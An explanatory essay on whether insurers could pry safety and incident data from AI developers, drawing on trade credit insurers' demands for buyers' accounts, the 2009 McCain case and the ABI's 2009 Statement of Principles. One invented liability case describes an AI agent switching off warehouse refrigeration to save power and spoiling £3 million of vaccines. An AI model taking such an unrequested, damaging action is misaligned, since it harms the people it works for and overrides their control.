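# Insurers' Information Demands as a Check on AI Developers' Safety and Incident Data

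## Trade credit insurance, liability insurance and the information insurers need

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the information about how safe their models are, and they decide how much of it to publish, except where a law requires disclosure. Insurers are natural candidates to try to obtain and check this information, because they would have money at stake and some of them already do something similar with companies' financial information. Trade credit insurers pay a seller when a business customer fails to pay an invoice. To stay solvent, they have to judge the finances of those customers, who are not their clients, sometimes from unpublished accounts.

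Part of what developers hold is safety evidence: test results, audits, safeguards and records that bear on how likely a model is to cause harm. Some of it comes from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers also hold incident data, meaning records of harms and near misses, including those that led to no claim. Outsiders have particular trouble learning of near misses, since nobody sues over an accident that almost happened. Governments get some of this. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, welcomes a Californian law that requires major developers to report their safeguards to the government. (Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, which is worth remembering when weighing the case for insurance.)

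Investors also have money at stake, and they recently got detailed information about one developer. In October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only a brief mention of existential risk in it. That is not very surprising, because investors ask about their own money, as insurers do. Whether an insurer's questions also bring out facts about safety depends on how an unsafe model would cost the insurer money, which varies by type of policy.

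### One sale on 60-day terms

In a hypothetical sale, a packaging manufacturer (the seller) delivers €100,000 worth of cartons to a food wholesaler (the buyer) and gives it 60 days to pay. This is in effect an unsecured loan, so the seller takes out a policy with a trade credit insurer and becomes the policyholder. Before the cartons leave the factory, the insurer examines the buyer's finances and sets a credit limit of €150,000, the most it will cover on sales to that buyer. On day 40 the buyer goes into liquidation. The insurer pays the seller 90% of the invoice, €90,000, and takes over the seller's right to pursue the buyer for the debt. The seller bears the other €10,000.

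If the wholesaler stays in business but does not pay, the seller must usually try to collect the debt for another 60 to 180 days before the insurer pays, according to *Trade Credit Insurance* (Jones 2010), a primer for the World Bank. If the wholesaler refuses to pay because the cartons arrived damaged, the insurer pays nothing until the seller has won the dispute. If the wholesaler's finances get worse during the policy, the insurer can reduce or cancel the credit limit, but only for future deliveries.

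An insurer that can change its mind in this way has a reason to keep monitoring the buyer. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) says insurers draw on financial statements, public records, visits to the buyer, and information from other policyholders that sell to the same buyer. The reports from other policyholders give the insurer information that no single seller has. The buyer has no contract with the insurer. Jones describes the buyer as unaware that the policy exists, although a visit from the insurer would presumably reveal it.

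*Credit insurance covers €9.58trn in trade as insolvencies rise* (Rosanes, 2026) puts trade credit insurance's share of world commerce at 14%. The International Credit Insurance & Surety Association (ICISA) reports that its members had €3.6 trillion of insured exposure in 2025, collected €9 billion in premiums and paid €3.2 billion in claims. Exposure is much smaller than the €9.58 trillion of insured trade mainly because it measures the sums at risk on one date, and the same credit limit can cover several invoices in a year.

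### One harm caused by an AI product

Trade credit insurance protects a company when its customers fail to pay, whereas liability insurance pays what the company legally owes to people it has harmed.

In another invented case, a software firm sells a warehouse an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its user's systems with little supervision. The agent switches off the refrigeration to save electricity, and vaccines worth £3 million spoil. The warehouse's owner sues, and a court orders the software firm to pay the £3 million. The firm's liability insurance has a policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, of £2 million, so the firm has to pay the remaining £1 million itself. Policies also have exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. If this policy had excluded damage caused by AI, the firm would have had to pay the full £3 million. Exclusions in trade credit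 insurance are mostly routine, such as cash sales and sales to governments.

Cases of this sort may become more common. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving models as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems, and names legal liability as one way this risk would affect investors.

Before selling either kind of policy, an insurer underwrites it, which means assessing the risk and deciding whether to cover it, on what terms, and at what price (the premium). Trade credit underwriters can draw on extensive records of companies' past behaviour. In 2010 Atradius, one of the three largest trade credit insurers, already held information on more than 52 million companies, according to Jones. Nothing comparable exists for AI developers. Trout thinks people make too much of this, since every new risk starts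 without a loss history, and testers can stress a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear power station. Trout worries more about the speed of change. An insurer that has learned what goes wrong with one generation of models may know little about the next.

### Why the insurer wants to know what the customer knows

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose a seller has 100 buyers, each owing it €100,000. Ninety of them have a 1% chance of failing within the year and ten have a 10% chance. Expected losses are €190,000, or 1.9% of the €10 million outstanding, so an insurer covering all the debts could charge slightly more than 1.9%. But if the seller knows which buyers are riskiest and can choose which debts to insure, it will insure only those ten. At a 1.9% rate, the insurer would then collect €19,000 in premiums against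 expected claims of €100,000.

Trade credit insurers rely partly on contract terms to stop sellers from insuring only their riskiest buyers. Most short-term policies are "whole turnover", which means the seller has to insure sales to all its buyers. The insurer also checks for itself which buyers are financially weak and sets their credit limits accordingly.

An insurer of AI developers could not rely on the contract in the same way. Each developer brings only its own risk, and there are few leading developers to spread losses across. If one has test results that alarm its own staff, it has more reason than its rivals to want a large policy. An insurer that cannot see those results will charge it much the same as the others. To avoid that, the insurer has to see the results or decline the business.

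Moral hazard is the tendency of people with insurance to take less care. A seller with full cover might ship to anybody who placed an order. According to Jones, this is why trade credit insurers normally cover no more than 85% to 90% of a loss, so that the seller always has something to lose. They also ask the seller at the start for three years of credit losses, a year's record of overdue invoices and a full account of how it collects its debts. Similarly, a developer with generous liability cover might shorten its testing before a release. Its insurer could leave part of every loss with the developer, but would still need to see what testing the developer did to know whether it had been shortened.

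Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger but argues that insurance can still make developers more careful than they would otherwise be. On this view, developers take too little care to begin with because they are racing for a market that may go mostly to the winner, and because each pays the full cost of safety research whose benefits its competitors share. An insurer could correct this, but the argument depends heavily on the insurer paying close attention to what developers do.

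An insurer can still make money without private information, though. Trout points to cyber insurance, where insurers struggle to price individual customers but have kept the line profitable, partly because crude proxies such as company size and economic sector work well enough in aggregate. A premium based on such proxies still rises as a developer deploys more, which may slow the developer down. But it doesn't reward a developer for being safer than a rival of the same size, and the insurer can set it without looking at any test results. Adverse selection and moral hazard therefore give an insurer a reason to want safety evidence, but the insurer may still decide that the evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it.

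### Buyer solvency and insurer solvency

Solvency, the ability to pay what one owes, can refer here to a buyer or an insurer. A trade credit insurer assesses a buyer's solvency because it insures against the buyer's failure to pay. An insurer's own solvency is its ability to pay claims. Its regulator supervises this, and the law requires insurers to hold capital against bad years. The *Global Insurance Market Report 2025* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), is referring to insurers' own solvency when it describes solvency as stable.

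A trade credit insurer's own solvency is closely tied to how well it judges the solvency of the buyers whose debts it insures, so it has a strong motive to assess them accurately. According to Jones, claims rose from 45% of premiums in 2007 to 85% in 2008, as the financial crisis spread and buyers failed.

Liability insurance for AI has no such direct link. The insurer pays when a model does harm and somebody is legally liable for it, but a solvent developer can have an unsafe model, or a series of near misses that cost its insurer nothing. An insurer can also protect its own solvency without learning anything about the risk, by lowering the policy limit, adding an exclusion or refusing the customer. Many trade credit insurers protected themselves in this way during the crisis of 2007 to 2009 by withdrawing cover. Critics accused them of deepening the recession, and the insurers replied that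 they were responding to economic reality.

### Three routes to a developer

An insurer could assess an AI developer when insuring the developer's own liability, deployers (businesses that use the developer's model in their products or work), or suppliers that the developer owes money.

Insuring the developer's liability is the most direct of these, because the insurer can make safety evidence a condition of cover. But this bargain is weakest for the largest losses. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they needed, at a time when some insurers were excluding AI risks and start-ups were moving in to cover them. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). For smaller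 losses, a rich developer may not need an insurer at all. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay for many lawsuits. Trout also expects major developers to insure themselves through captives, as Google and Microsoft already do. Captives are subsidiaries that exist only to insure their parent company, which makes them too close to it to act as a check.

When the insurer covers deployers or suppliers instead, its position is much closer to that of a trade credit insurer, because the company it needs to know about is not its client.

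The software firm in the warehouse case was probably a deployer whose agent ran on a model it had bought access to. If the fault lay in the model, the firm's insurer paid for a weakness that neither it nor the firm could have seen. An insurer that covers several hundred deployers of the same model has far more reason to ask the developer about it than any one deployer has, because a single flaw could produce claims from all of them. Cyber insurance offers a partial precedent. Trout describes insurers that stopped relying on annual questionnaires and now scan their policyholders' defences continuously, helped by partnerships with the big cloud companies that already held much of the information. However, those companies were supplying information about their customers, while a developer would have to supply information about itself.

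Insurance that protects a developer's suppliers if the developer fails to pay is standard trade credit insurance, and the sums involved are very large. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, though these commitments become debts only as suppliers deliver. Marsh's *Protecting power investments during the data center boom* describes power companies buying trade credit insurance in case a data centre fails to pay for its electricity. Marsh, a broker that sells such policies, reports arranging a mixture of credit protections for one exposure of more than $5 billion. This is far from the product's usual use, because trade credit insurers generally cover debts due within a year and most of these power contracts run for 15 years.

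Insurers do not carry all of this risk, and they disagree about how much more they can take. The Information reports that cloud and chip companies have promised to pay the rent on some data centres if the tenant, often an AI developer, cannot. Banks also want cover for their loans. Barclays has been sounding out insurers about more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026). The same article cites a survey in which several insurers of this kind of lending said they were at or near their limits for data centres. But the big trade credit insurers Coface and Allianz said in Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026) that they were not worried about capacity.

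Trade credit insurers are already studying the AI industry. Allianz Trade, which has more than 1,000 analysts, sees overheating among data centres and "model providers" (AI developers). Its article *The AI boom* (2026) lists the dangers as debt, uncertain demand, technology that goes out of date and shortages of parts. It does not mention whether the models are safe. The article is marketing, and the underwriters' own files may cover more. The omission still makes sense, because an unsafe model matters to a supplier's insurer only if it threatens the developer's ability to pay its bills.

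## How trade credit insurers get private accounts from companies they do not insure

A trade credit insurer has no contract with the buyers it assesses, so it cannot require them to answer its questions. Many answer anyway, and some share unpublished figures. They do this because the insurer decides how much of the credit they get from suppliers to cover, and a supplier that loses its cover may stop selling to them on credit.

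### From the request to the credit limit

The seller first asks the insurer for a credit limit equal to the most it expects the buyer to owe at any one time. Atradius' *Credit insurance FAQ* advises sellers to ask before they accept an order, and to allow for seasonal peaks and growth. The packaging manufacturer in the earlier example might ask for €150,000 on an order of €100,000 because it expects a second order before the buyer has paid for the first. As the buyer pays each invoice, that amount becomes available again under the limit. Sellers often skip this request for their smallest buyers because, according to Jones, they can usually trade up to a discretionary amount without notifying the insurer, which may not know who those buyers are.

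For larger buyers, the insurer starts with published accounts. British companies file theirs at Companies House, a public register, but the figures are old by the time anyone reads them. If a company files nine months after its year-end, its latest public figures are 21 months old just before the next filing. During the pandemic, the UK government gave companies three extra months to file, and the broker Marsh warned its clients that insurers would typically consider such old accounts useless for underwriting.

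Insurers therefore ask for management accounts, the current figures a company prepares for its own use. Companies seldom have these accounts audited. *McCain, the chip maker, frozen out by Credit insurer* (Accountancy Age, 2009) includes a commentary questioning why an insurer should trust them.

The buyer has much less control over its payment record. When an invoice has been overdue for longer than the policy allows, the seller has to tell the insurer, and Atradius normally suspends cover for new deliveries until the buyer pays what is overdue. The three largest insurers had over 60% of the world market in 2020, according to *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022) from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. An insurer of that size often covers several of a buyer's suppliers, so it can tell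 whether the buyer is paying all of them late or is in a dispute with one.

Insurers get the rest of their information from public records and visits, although they can visit few buyers. Allianz Trade advertises risk grades for 289 million businesses but has only about a thousand analysts, so computers must grade nearly all of them. Atradius' *The power to predict* describes a score from 1 to 100 that ranks buyers by how likely they are to default within twelve months, with 100 meaning that the buyer has already defaulted. The score combines the buyer's accounts with other data and the underwriters' experience.

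The score is only one factor an Atradius underwriter considers when setting the limit, which also depends on how much liability Atradius is willing to accept. A refusal may therefore mean that the buyer is financially weak, or only that Atradius already has as much exposure to that buyer as it wants.

A buyer can give an insurer a full set of management accounts, and the seller will normally see only the credit limit. *Recommended conditions for trade credit-insurance to best support the economy*, by the industry body ICISA, says that insurers generally keep buyers' information confidential. It asks governments to let insurers process that information freely, provided that the result is not a public rating.

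### Monitoring, cuts and appeals

According to Jones, when the insurer learns during the policy that a buyer is or may be in difficulty, it warns every supplier it insures that sells to that buyer. The ESRB explains that if the insurer also withdraws the suppliers' limits for that buyer, the withdrawal takes effect immediately or after a grace period, depending on the contract, and the rest of each supplier's policy continues.

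If the insurer grants no credit limit for a buyer, the seller can still deliver at its own risk. Atradius says businesses often respond by shortening payment terms, selling less to the buyer or asking for part of the price in advance.

A seller that thinks the insurer is mistaken can appeal. Marsh says the seller typically gets newer or more detailed figures from the buyer and passes them to the insurer, which then reviews the limit. The figures should include at least a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement, and draft accounts are acceptable. Some sellers would rather not ask a good customer for its private accounts, so the broker can put the insurer in touch with the buyer directly. Either way, the seller could lose the sale, so it has its own reason to press the buyer for the information the insurer wants.

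### Why buyers answer

Suppose a manufacturer buys £1m of materials a month from each of ten suppliers and pays after 30 days, so it owes them £10m at any moment. If an insurer that covers all ten withdraws and they all ask for payment in advance, the manufacturer has to pay £10m for last month's deliveries and another £10m for the coming month's, all within a month. Its payments then return to £10m a month, but it has had to find an extra £10m to replace the lost credit. A manufacturer with £50m in the bank could manage this easily. One with £3m would have to borrow the rest within weeks, possibly from a bank that also knows the insurer has withdrawn.

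The insurer still bears risk during that month because it covers the old deliveries. If it pays 90% of losses and the manufacturer fails at once, it owes the suppliers up to £9m. Euler Hermes (now Allianz Trade) had this problem with Woolworths, a British retail chain that went into administration in late 2008. Insurance Times reported at the time that insurers had withdrawn cover from Woolworths' suppliers but were still honouring some existing contracts. Insurance Times' *Euler Hermes speaks out over Thomas Cook claims* reports that Euler Hermes lost €68m in that quarter after paying claims to the suppliers.

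The example exaggerates the insurer's power, because usually only about 20% of suppliers are insured, according to Insurance Times. If only two of the ten suppliers had cover, the manufacturer would need £2m, unless the other eight heard of the withdrawal and reacted the same way. Martin Williams of Graydon, a credit reference agency, expected them to, because suppliers in a nervous market would ask what the insurer knew that they didn't. Insurers have more direct influence over international trade, where they carry 60% of the credit risk, according to an estimate cited by the ESRB. In domestic trade, sellers carry 85% of the risk themselves.

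A buyer with good figures gains by showing them, so an insurer has some reason to suspect a buyer that refuses. Fabrice Desnos, who ran Euler Hermes in the UK, said that a company which kept its figures from the insurer evidently didn't think its suppliers needed to know them. But a sound company may refuse because it fears leaks or resents the paperwork. A company in serious trouble gains nothing from an honest answer, since it would lose the cover anyway once the insurer saw its figures. The threat of losing cover therefore works best on companies that are sound enough to keep it after showing their figures but too short of cash to do without their suppliers' credit.

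An AI developer with Anthropic's $131 billion on hand could pay many suppliers in advance, so a supplier's insurer would have little to threaten it with. A smaller developer that rents its computing power on credit would be much easier to press for its accounts.

### McCain in 2009

In early April 2009 the Sunday Telegraph reported that Euler Hermes had withdrawn cover from suppliers to the UK arm of the frozen chip maker McCain Foods. McCain's latest published accounts ran only to June 2007. Insurance Times' *Frozen food firm failed to provide accounts to Euler Hermes* quotes a letter in which the insurer called those accounts "too old for underwriting purposes". Euler Hermes wanted audited accounts for the year to June 2008 and management accounts up to December. It had asked for recent figures several times, but McCain had refused, and the insurer had also failed to get a meeting.

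McCain told Accountancy Age it was "disappointed" that Euler Hermes could not wait two more weeks (*McCain UK hits back as suppliers’ cover is frozen*, 2009). It said it had an exemplary record of paying its bills, in some cases to suppliers it had used for three generations. It was also within the legal deadline for filing its accounts for the year to June 2008, which it sent to Companies House on 21 April. They showed a pre-tax profit of £36.1m, up 56% on the year before, according to Accountancy Age's *Whitehall backs demands for ‘sensitive’ accounts*.

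McCain's profit shows that it was healthy before the crash, but not that Euler Hermes had misjudged it. The accounts stopped in June 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis, so they don't show how McCain traded over the following winter. Euler Hermes had asked for figures up to December for that reason. Still, nobody produced any sign of trouble, and Williams said there was not even a suggestion of it. Euler Hermes presumably knew from its own policyholders whether McCain was paying on time. If the record was as good as McCain said, the insurer did not accept it as a substitute for current accounts. Euler Hermes explained that it might have given buyers the benefit of the doubt in the past, but now it needed convincing that they would survive.

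The ABI defended the demand for current figures, arguing that an insurer has to judge how a company is trading now and how it will trade in future. It said that the last filed accounts might "reflect a vastly different trading environment", so companies would need to supply management accounts and financial projections. The government accepted this argument insofar as it relied on management accounts for its own top-up insurance scheme.

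The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers, did not object to insurers wanting to know more, but it worried about where the information would go. Its director of company affairs, Matthew Fell, said that companies were getting "more and more onerous information requests", and that listed companies would be disclosing sensitive information. Williams thought it would be a serious problem if a public company had to show an insurer its management accounts before updating its shareholders. This did not apply to McCain, which is privately owned.

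Desnos answered, in Accountancy Age's *‘Insolvencies are not our fault,’ says Euler chief* (2009), that companies share their figures with the insurer in confidence. This meets only part of the objection, because an insurer that withdraws cover after reading a company's latest figures tells suppliers something about those figures, even if it never discloses them.

McCain made its legally required filings on time and could probably annoy an insurer without much risk. The same refusal would have been riskier for less profitable companies, and Williams said there were "more and more cases like McCain's".

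### What the right to cancel does to the insurer

Yang, Bakshi and Chen (2021) explain in *Trade Credit Insurance: Operational Value and Contract Choice* why an insurer that can cancel its cover has more reason to monitor the buyer. They model a single sale as a game between a seller and an insurer, each acting in its own interest. The seller can deliver on credit or sell the goods elsewhere for less. Before the seller decides, the insurer can pay to monitor the buyer, but the seller cannot verify whether it did.

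In an invented example, the packaging manufacturer can sell its cartons on credit for €100,000 or to a cash buyer for €85,000. Monitoring costs the insurer €1,000 and shows which of three conditions the credit buyer is in.

| Condition of the buyer | Probability | Chance of default | Average proceeds of a credit sale, without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 2% | €98,000 |
| Worrying | 10% | 20% | €80,000 |
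| Dire | 10% | 60% | €40,000 |

Without information about the buyer's condition, the manufacturer does better to sell on credit, which brings in €90,400 on average. Once it knows the buyer's condition, it should sell on credit only if the buyer is financially sound.

Suppose first that the policy covers the whole loss and the insurer cannot cancel it. The manufacturer is sure of its €100,000, so it delivers even to a buyer in dire condition. The insurer has no reason to spend €1,000 on checking the buyer, because it must cover any loss regardless of what it learns. A deductible, the part of the loss that the seller bears, would make the manufacturer more careful. But selling on credit earns it €15,000 more than selling for cash. With a worrying buyer, it has a 20% chance of losing the deductible, which outweighs that €15,000 only if the deductible exceeds €75,000. Such a policy would hardly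 insure the manufacturer, and it would leave the insurer with less than a quarter of the loss, which would weaken the insurer's own reason to monitor.

Now suppose that the insurer charges a premium of €3,250 and can cancel before delivery by refunding it. If the buyer is sound, the expected claim is €2,000 and the insurer keeps the cover in place. If the buyer is worrying, the expected claim is €20,000 and the insurer gladly gives back the €3,250. The manufacturer then sells to the cash buyer, which is the right decision, and it needed no deductible to get there. The premium exactly pays for the monitoring, the expected claims and the refunds. (Real premiums are far lower, because real buyers are mostly far safer than this one.)

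The insurer's right to cancel costs the seller money when the alternative to a credit sale gets worse. Suppose that in a recession the cash buyer offers only €70,000. Delivering on credit to a worrying buyer is now worthwhile, since it brings in €80,000 on average. But the insurer has no share in the profit on the sale, so it still compares a €20,000 expected claim with a €3,250 refund and cancels. The manufacturer can take the cash and give up €10,000 of expected income, or deliver uninsured with a one-in-five chance of not being paid. Yang, Bakshi and Chen call this over-cancellation. They mention Total Security Systems, a small British supplier that lost its cover on a £100,000 order in 2009. It thought the buyer was probably safe but turned the order down because it was unwilling to deliver without insurance.

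In the model, cheaper monitoring can make over-cancellation worse because competition then brings premiums down, leaving the insurer with less to refund when it cancels. According to the paper, this may help explain why sellers complained so much about unreasonable cancellations after insurers had improved their information systems.

In another version of the model, the seller cannot check what the insurer tells it. The insurer then has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because a frightened seller doesn't deliver and so never makes a claim. The insurer can issue a warning for free but must pay a refund if it cancels cover, so the seller has reason to take a cancellation seriously. But if the insurer cancels cover on both risky and very risky buyers, the seller cannot tell which kind its buyer is. McCain's suppliers were in roughly this position.

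Yang, Bakshi and Chen think their results may apply to other insurance in which the insurer can monitor a third party better than the policyholder can. Insurance for deployers of AI would fit if developers let insurers examine their models. An insurer that could cancel cover for a model at short notice would have more reason to keep examining it than one committed for a year. But it would probably also stop covering some models that were safe enough, because it would not share in the deployers' profits from using them.

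The model leaves out two things that mattered in 2009. The buyer makes no decisions, so it cannot refuse to hand over its accounts. The buyer's chance of default also stays the same when the insurer withdraws cover, which the paper acknowledges may not hold in practice.

### How accurate the assessments are

There is little public evidence about how well insurers judge buyers. *Loss Shocks in Export Credit Insurance Markets* reports that there was no earlier research on the conduct of private trade credit insurers. Atradius calls its buyer rating "statistically sound", but its brochure gives no figures for how many of the buyers it rated as risky later defaulted. A proper test would compare ratings or limit cuts with what happened to the buyers afterwards, and insurers hold most of the data for it.

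There is better evidence for one of the ingredients, payment records. Hirshleifer, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Do Trade Creditors Possess Private Information?*, found that companies that paid their suppliers late tended to perform worse afterwards and to have a higher risk of default. Late payment could have been a good sign, since a strong company can make its suppliers wait. The finding suggests that the payment records insurers collect are worth having, but it doesn't show whether insurers use them well.

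Claims are a rough check on how accurately insurers judge buyers. Claims nearly doubled as a share of premiums in 2008, so insurers failed to avoid many bad buyers even though they had private accounts and could cut limits. They still kept claims below premiums in a very bad year. But low claims would not prove that an insurer was accurate, because an insurer can also keep claims low by refusing too many buyers.

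Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 buyers are going to fail within a year, and the insurer withdraws cover from 100, including 16 of the 20. It has caught 80% of the failures, but 84 of the 100 buyers it dropped were going to survive. The insurer pays claims on the four failures it missed, but loses only some premiums on the 84 false alarms. It will therefore tend to accept many false alarms, and the companies it wrongly drops will think its judgement is poor.

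Kenning's *Trade credit recovery in the balance* cites a 2009 British Retail Consortium survey in which 92% of large retailers and 74% of small and medium-sized ones said that trade credit insurers did not assess risk accurately. Retailers are buyers and want their suppliers to have cover, so their opinion is weak evidence of how often the insurers were wrong. In the same survey, 38% of large retailers and 28% of the others said that cuts in cover had hurt their business, which they were in a better position to know.

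Brokers complained that from October 2008 insurers were making central decisions to withdraw from whole sectors, such as haulage, retail and construction. Steve Foulsham of the British Insurance Brokers' Association said that many profitable businesses lost cover because they were "in the wrong sector". Brokers have an interest too, as they earn their living by finding cover for clients. Xavier Denecker of Coface replied that his company excluded no sector. But Martin Holland of the broker Heath Lambert, defending the insurers, more or less conceded the complaint when he said that they had stopped withdrawing cover wholesale and become more scientific.

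If the brokers were right, some insurers stopped relying on private accounts just when those accounts would have been most useful. A company's sector is a crude proxy for its risk, like the company size that cyber insurers use, and a buyer that shares its accounts gains nothing from doing so if the insurer is withdrawing from its whole industry.

### Whether a withdrawal can cause the failure it predicts

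Bay Trading, a British clothing chain, collapsed in April 2009, soon after Euler Hermes withdrew cover from its suppliers. Its auditors had been about to attach a warning to its accounts. Accountancy Age's *Cool heads needed in the insurance crisis* blamed the insurer for pushing the company into administration. Desnos would not discuss individual cases but said that businesses were using insurers as scapegoats. Both views could be partly right. The auditors' planned warning suggests that the company was already in trouble, and suppliers who read it might have demanded cash anyway. The withdrawal could still have hastened the failure, or perhaps caused it.

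The ESRB describes several ways withdrawals of cover could deepen a recession. Sellers may demand payment in advance, as in the £10m example, which drains their buyers' cash. They may keep extending credit without cover, in which case one buyer's failure can cause its suppliers to fail too. Or they may stop selling to the buyer.

Rules meant to keep insurers solvent may add to the problem. Regulators use past losses to set how much capital insurers must hold, and those losses were modest partly because insurers cut cover in every crisis. An insurer that kept its limits through the next crisis might lose more than its capital could absorb, so it is sensible for the insurer to cut again.

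Trade credit insurers had about €40 billion of exposure in Belgium at the end of 2019, but only €31 billion in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The government introduced a support scheme in April, and cover soon returned to roughly its earlier level. The ESRB concludes that the insurers' own choices drove both changes, since trade itself could not have fallen and recovered that quickly. Government support may have improved some buyers' prospects, but the more obvious change was in who would bear the losses. A cut to a buyer's limit during a crisis is therefore a poor guide to that buyer's condition.

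It is harder to establish how much damage such cuts do. The ESRB cites an estimate that withdrawals of cover caused 5% to 9% of the fall in world exports during the financial crisis. In the pandemic, European governments stepped in too early for anyone to see what would have happened without them, and insolvencies in Europe fell in 2020. The UK's scheme aimed to reduce "the likelihood of business failure" from an abrupt withdrawal of cover, according to BEIS's *Trade credit reinsurance scheme rules 2021* (2021), so the British government at least took the danger seriously. Two of the ESRB's member institutions disagreed with the note's conclusion that trade credit insurance could be a source of systemic risk. The arguments the note lists on their side include that there is little evidence of harm beyond the insured companies and that trade credit insurance is uncommon in many regions of the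 world.

Whether a company survives losing its suppliers' cover depends mostly on its cash. McCain could keep operating, while a company that has £3m in the bank and needs £10m might well fail when it would otherwise have survived. Such failures also make the insurers' accuracy harder to measure, because when a buyer fails soon after an insurer withdraws cover, the insurer's records will show a correct prediction even if the withdrawal caused the failure.

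## What the 2009 Statement of Principles promised and to whom

On 21 April 2009 the Association of British Insurers published a Statement of Principles on Trade Credit Insurance, its first guidance for this part of the industry. Eight insurers agreed to follow it. They promised to explain their decisions better to policyholders, but what they said to buyers was mostly a request for more information.

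### Why the insurers published it

Trade credit insurers had 8,366 claims in the last quarter of 2008, 51% more than a year earlier, according to Insurance Age's *2008 sees 51% increase in trade credit claims*. Claims for the whole year came to £360m on £302.5bn of insured sales, up from £257m on £282bn in 2007, so the cost of claims rose from about 91p to £1.19 for every £1,000 of sales.

The insurers responded by cutting cover for suppliers to retailers such as Woolworths and to other companies. In February 2009, for example, Euler Hermes reduced cover for suppliers to the steelmaker Corus (Graham Buck, Association of Corporate Treasurers, 2009). In a CBI survey of manufacturers, 72% said cover had become harder to get. Bill Grimsey, who ran the DIY chain Focus, called the insurers "fair-weather friends" and wanted the government eventually to take over the market and appoint a regulated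 credit assessor.

Stuart Lawson of the broker Aon thought the insurers had helped to cause their own difficulties. Over the previous five years their premium rates had typically fallen by 35% to 40% while their exposure grew by around 45%, because many of them had put revenue ahead of assessing risk. They had often assumed a buyer was sound because they had heard no bad news about it. When the recession came, they had to tighten up quickly. Lawson's colleague Susan Ross said insurers could not review every company individually when they were worried about a whole sector or country, so there were "a lot of machine-driven decisions".

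The government was also about to put public money into the market. Post's *Trade credit insurers calm the political waters* reports that the ABI told a meeting of MPs in May that officials had first approached it about a support scheme the previous November and had sworn it to secrecy. The Chancellor announced the scheme in his Budget on 22 April, one day after the Statement came out. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only insurers that had signed the Statement could offer the scheme.

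### Who had to tell what to whom

The legal blog InsureReinsure describes the Statement as an outline of how the insurers operate and "what policyholders can expect". The blog, Insurance Age and the ABI itself summarised the commitments as follows.

| Subject | Who tells whom | What they tell |
|---|---|---|
| How insurers assess risk | Insurers tell policyholders | A general account of how they reach decisions |
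| What a fair assessment needs | Buyers and policyholders tell insurers | The buyer's financial position |
| Stopping or substantially cutting cover | Insurers tell policyholders, on request | Their reasons |
| Appeals | Insurers tell policyholders | A prompt decision |
| Cooperation with banks | Insurers work with banks and companies | Nothing specific |

The account of how insurers assess risk was general. It could help a seller understand how its insurer judges buyers, but not what the insurer had concluded about any particular buyer.

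None of the summaries defines a "fair assessment of risk". The ABI linked it to the information insurers need and to openness about the buyer's finances, which makes fairness partly the buyer's responsibility. If a buyer withholds its current accounts, as McCain did, the insurer can answer any complaint by saying that it had too little information. The ABI's companion document, *Advice to Businesses Regarding Information Requests from Trade Credit Insurers*, covered what insurers expect to receive from their clients and from "the companies they trade with", according to Insurance Age's *Statement of Principles published*. The advice was therefore also meant for buyers, but as suppliers of information.

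The promise to give reasons was probably the most useful one to sellers. They had to ask for the reasons, but this was a small burden because a seller knows when it has lost its credit limit. The harder problem is that the insurer may have learned the reason in confidence. Suppose the food wholesaler in the earlier example shows the insurer its management accounts, which reveal that it has just lost its largest customer. The insurer cuts the packaging manufacturer's limit from €150,000 to €50,000, and the manufacturer asks why. A full answer would disclose the wholesaler's confidential information. If the insurer says only that the wholesaler's rating has fallen, it has given a reason, but the manufacturer cannot check it or use it in an appeal. This will happen more often as insurers obtain more private information from buyers.

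Appeals need a quick decision because the seller may have an order waiting, but the summaries mention neither a deadline nor anyone outside the insurer who would hear them.

Banks often lend to sellers against their unpaid invoices, and more willingly if the invoices are insured, so a seller that loses its cover may also lose some of its borrowing. The insurers promised to work with banks and companies to help as many UK companies as possible keep trading. This was an aim, and it would be hard to show that an insurer had failed to pursue it.

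### What buyers and the public got

In 2008 credit insurers had just over 14,000 UK clients, who sold to more than 250,000 UK businesses, according to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform in *Government's trade credit insurance top up scheme goes live* (2009). That is about 18 buyers for every policyholder, although some companies were both. The summaries mention no right for a buyer to hear the insurer's reasons, see its own rating, correct an error or appeal.

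A buyer could still benefit indirectly if its supplier asked for the reasons, passed them on and appealed with better figures. But a supplier with plenty of other customers might instead stop selling to the buyer on credit.

The insurers had some grounds for leaving buyers out. Policyholders pay for the service, and explaining decisions to a quarter of a million other businesses would have been expensive. Lawson complained that press coverage was "buyer-centric", when the product exists to protect suppliers. But a buyer knows its own finances better than its suppliers do, so it is the most likely to notice an insurer's mistake, and it may also have the most to lose from one. An insurer that wanted accurate assessments would have had reason to tell buyers more, even if it owed them nothing.

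The Statement promised the public very little. The ABI released its claims totals along with it, but the summaries include no commitment to publish how many limits insurers had cut, how many policyholders appealed or how many appeals succeeded. The closest thing to a public promise was the aim of keeping UK companies trading.

### The £5bn top-up scheme

The Statement was not legally binding, and the summaries describe no penalty for ignoring it. Any force it had came mainly from the government's top-up scheme, which ran from 1 May to 31 December 2009 and offered up to £5bn of extra cover.

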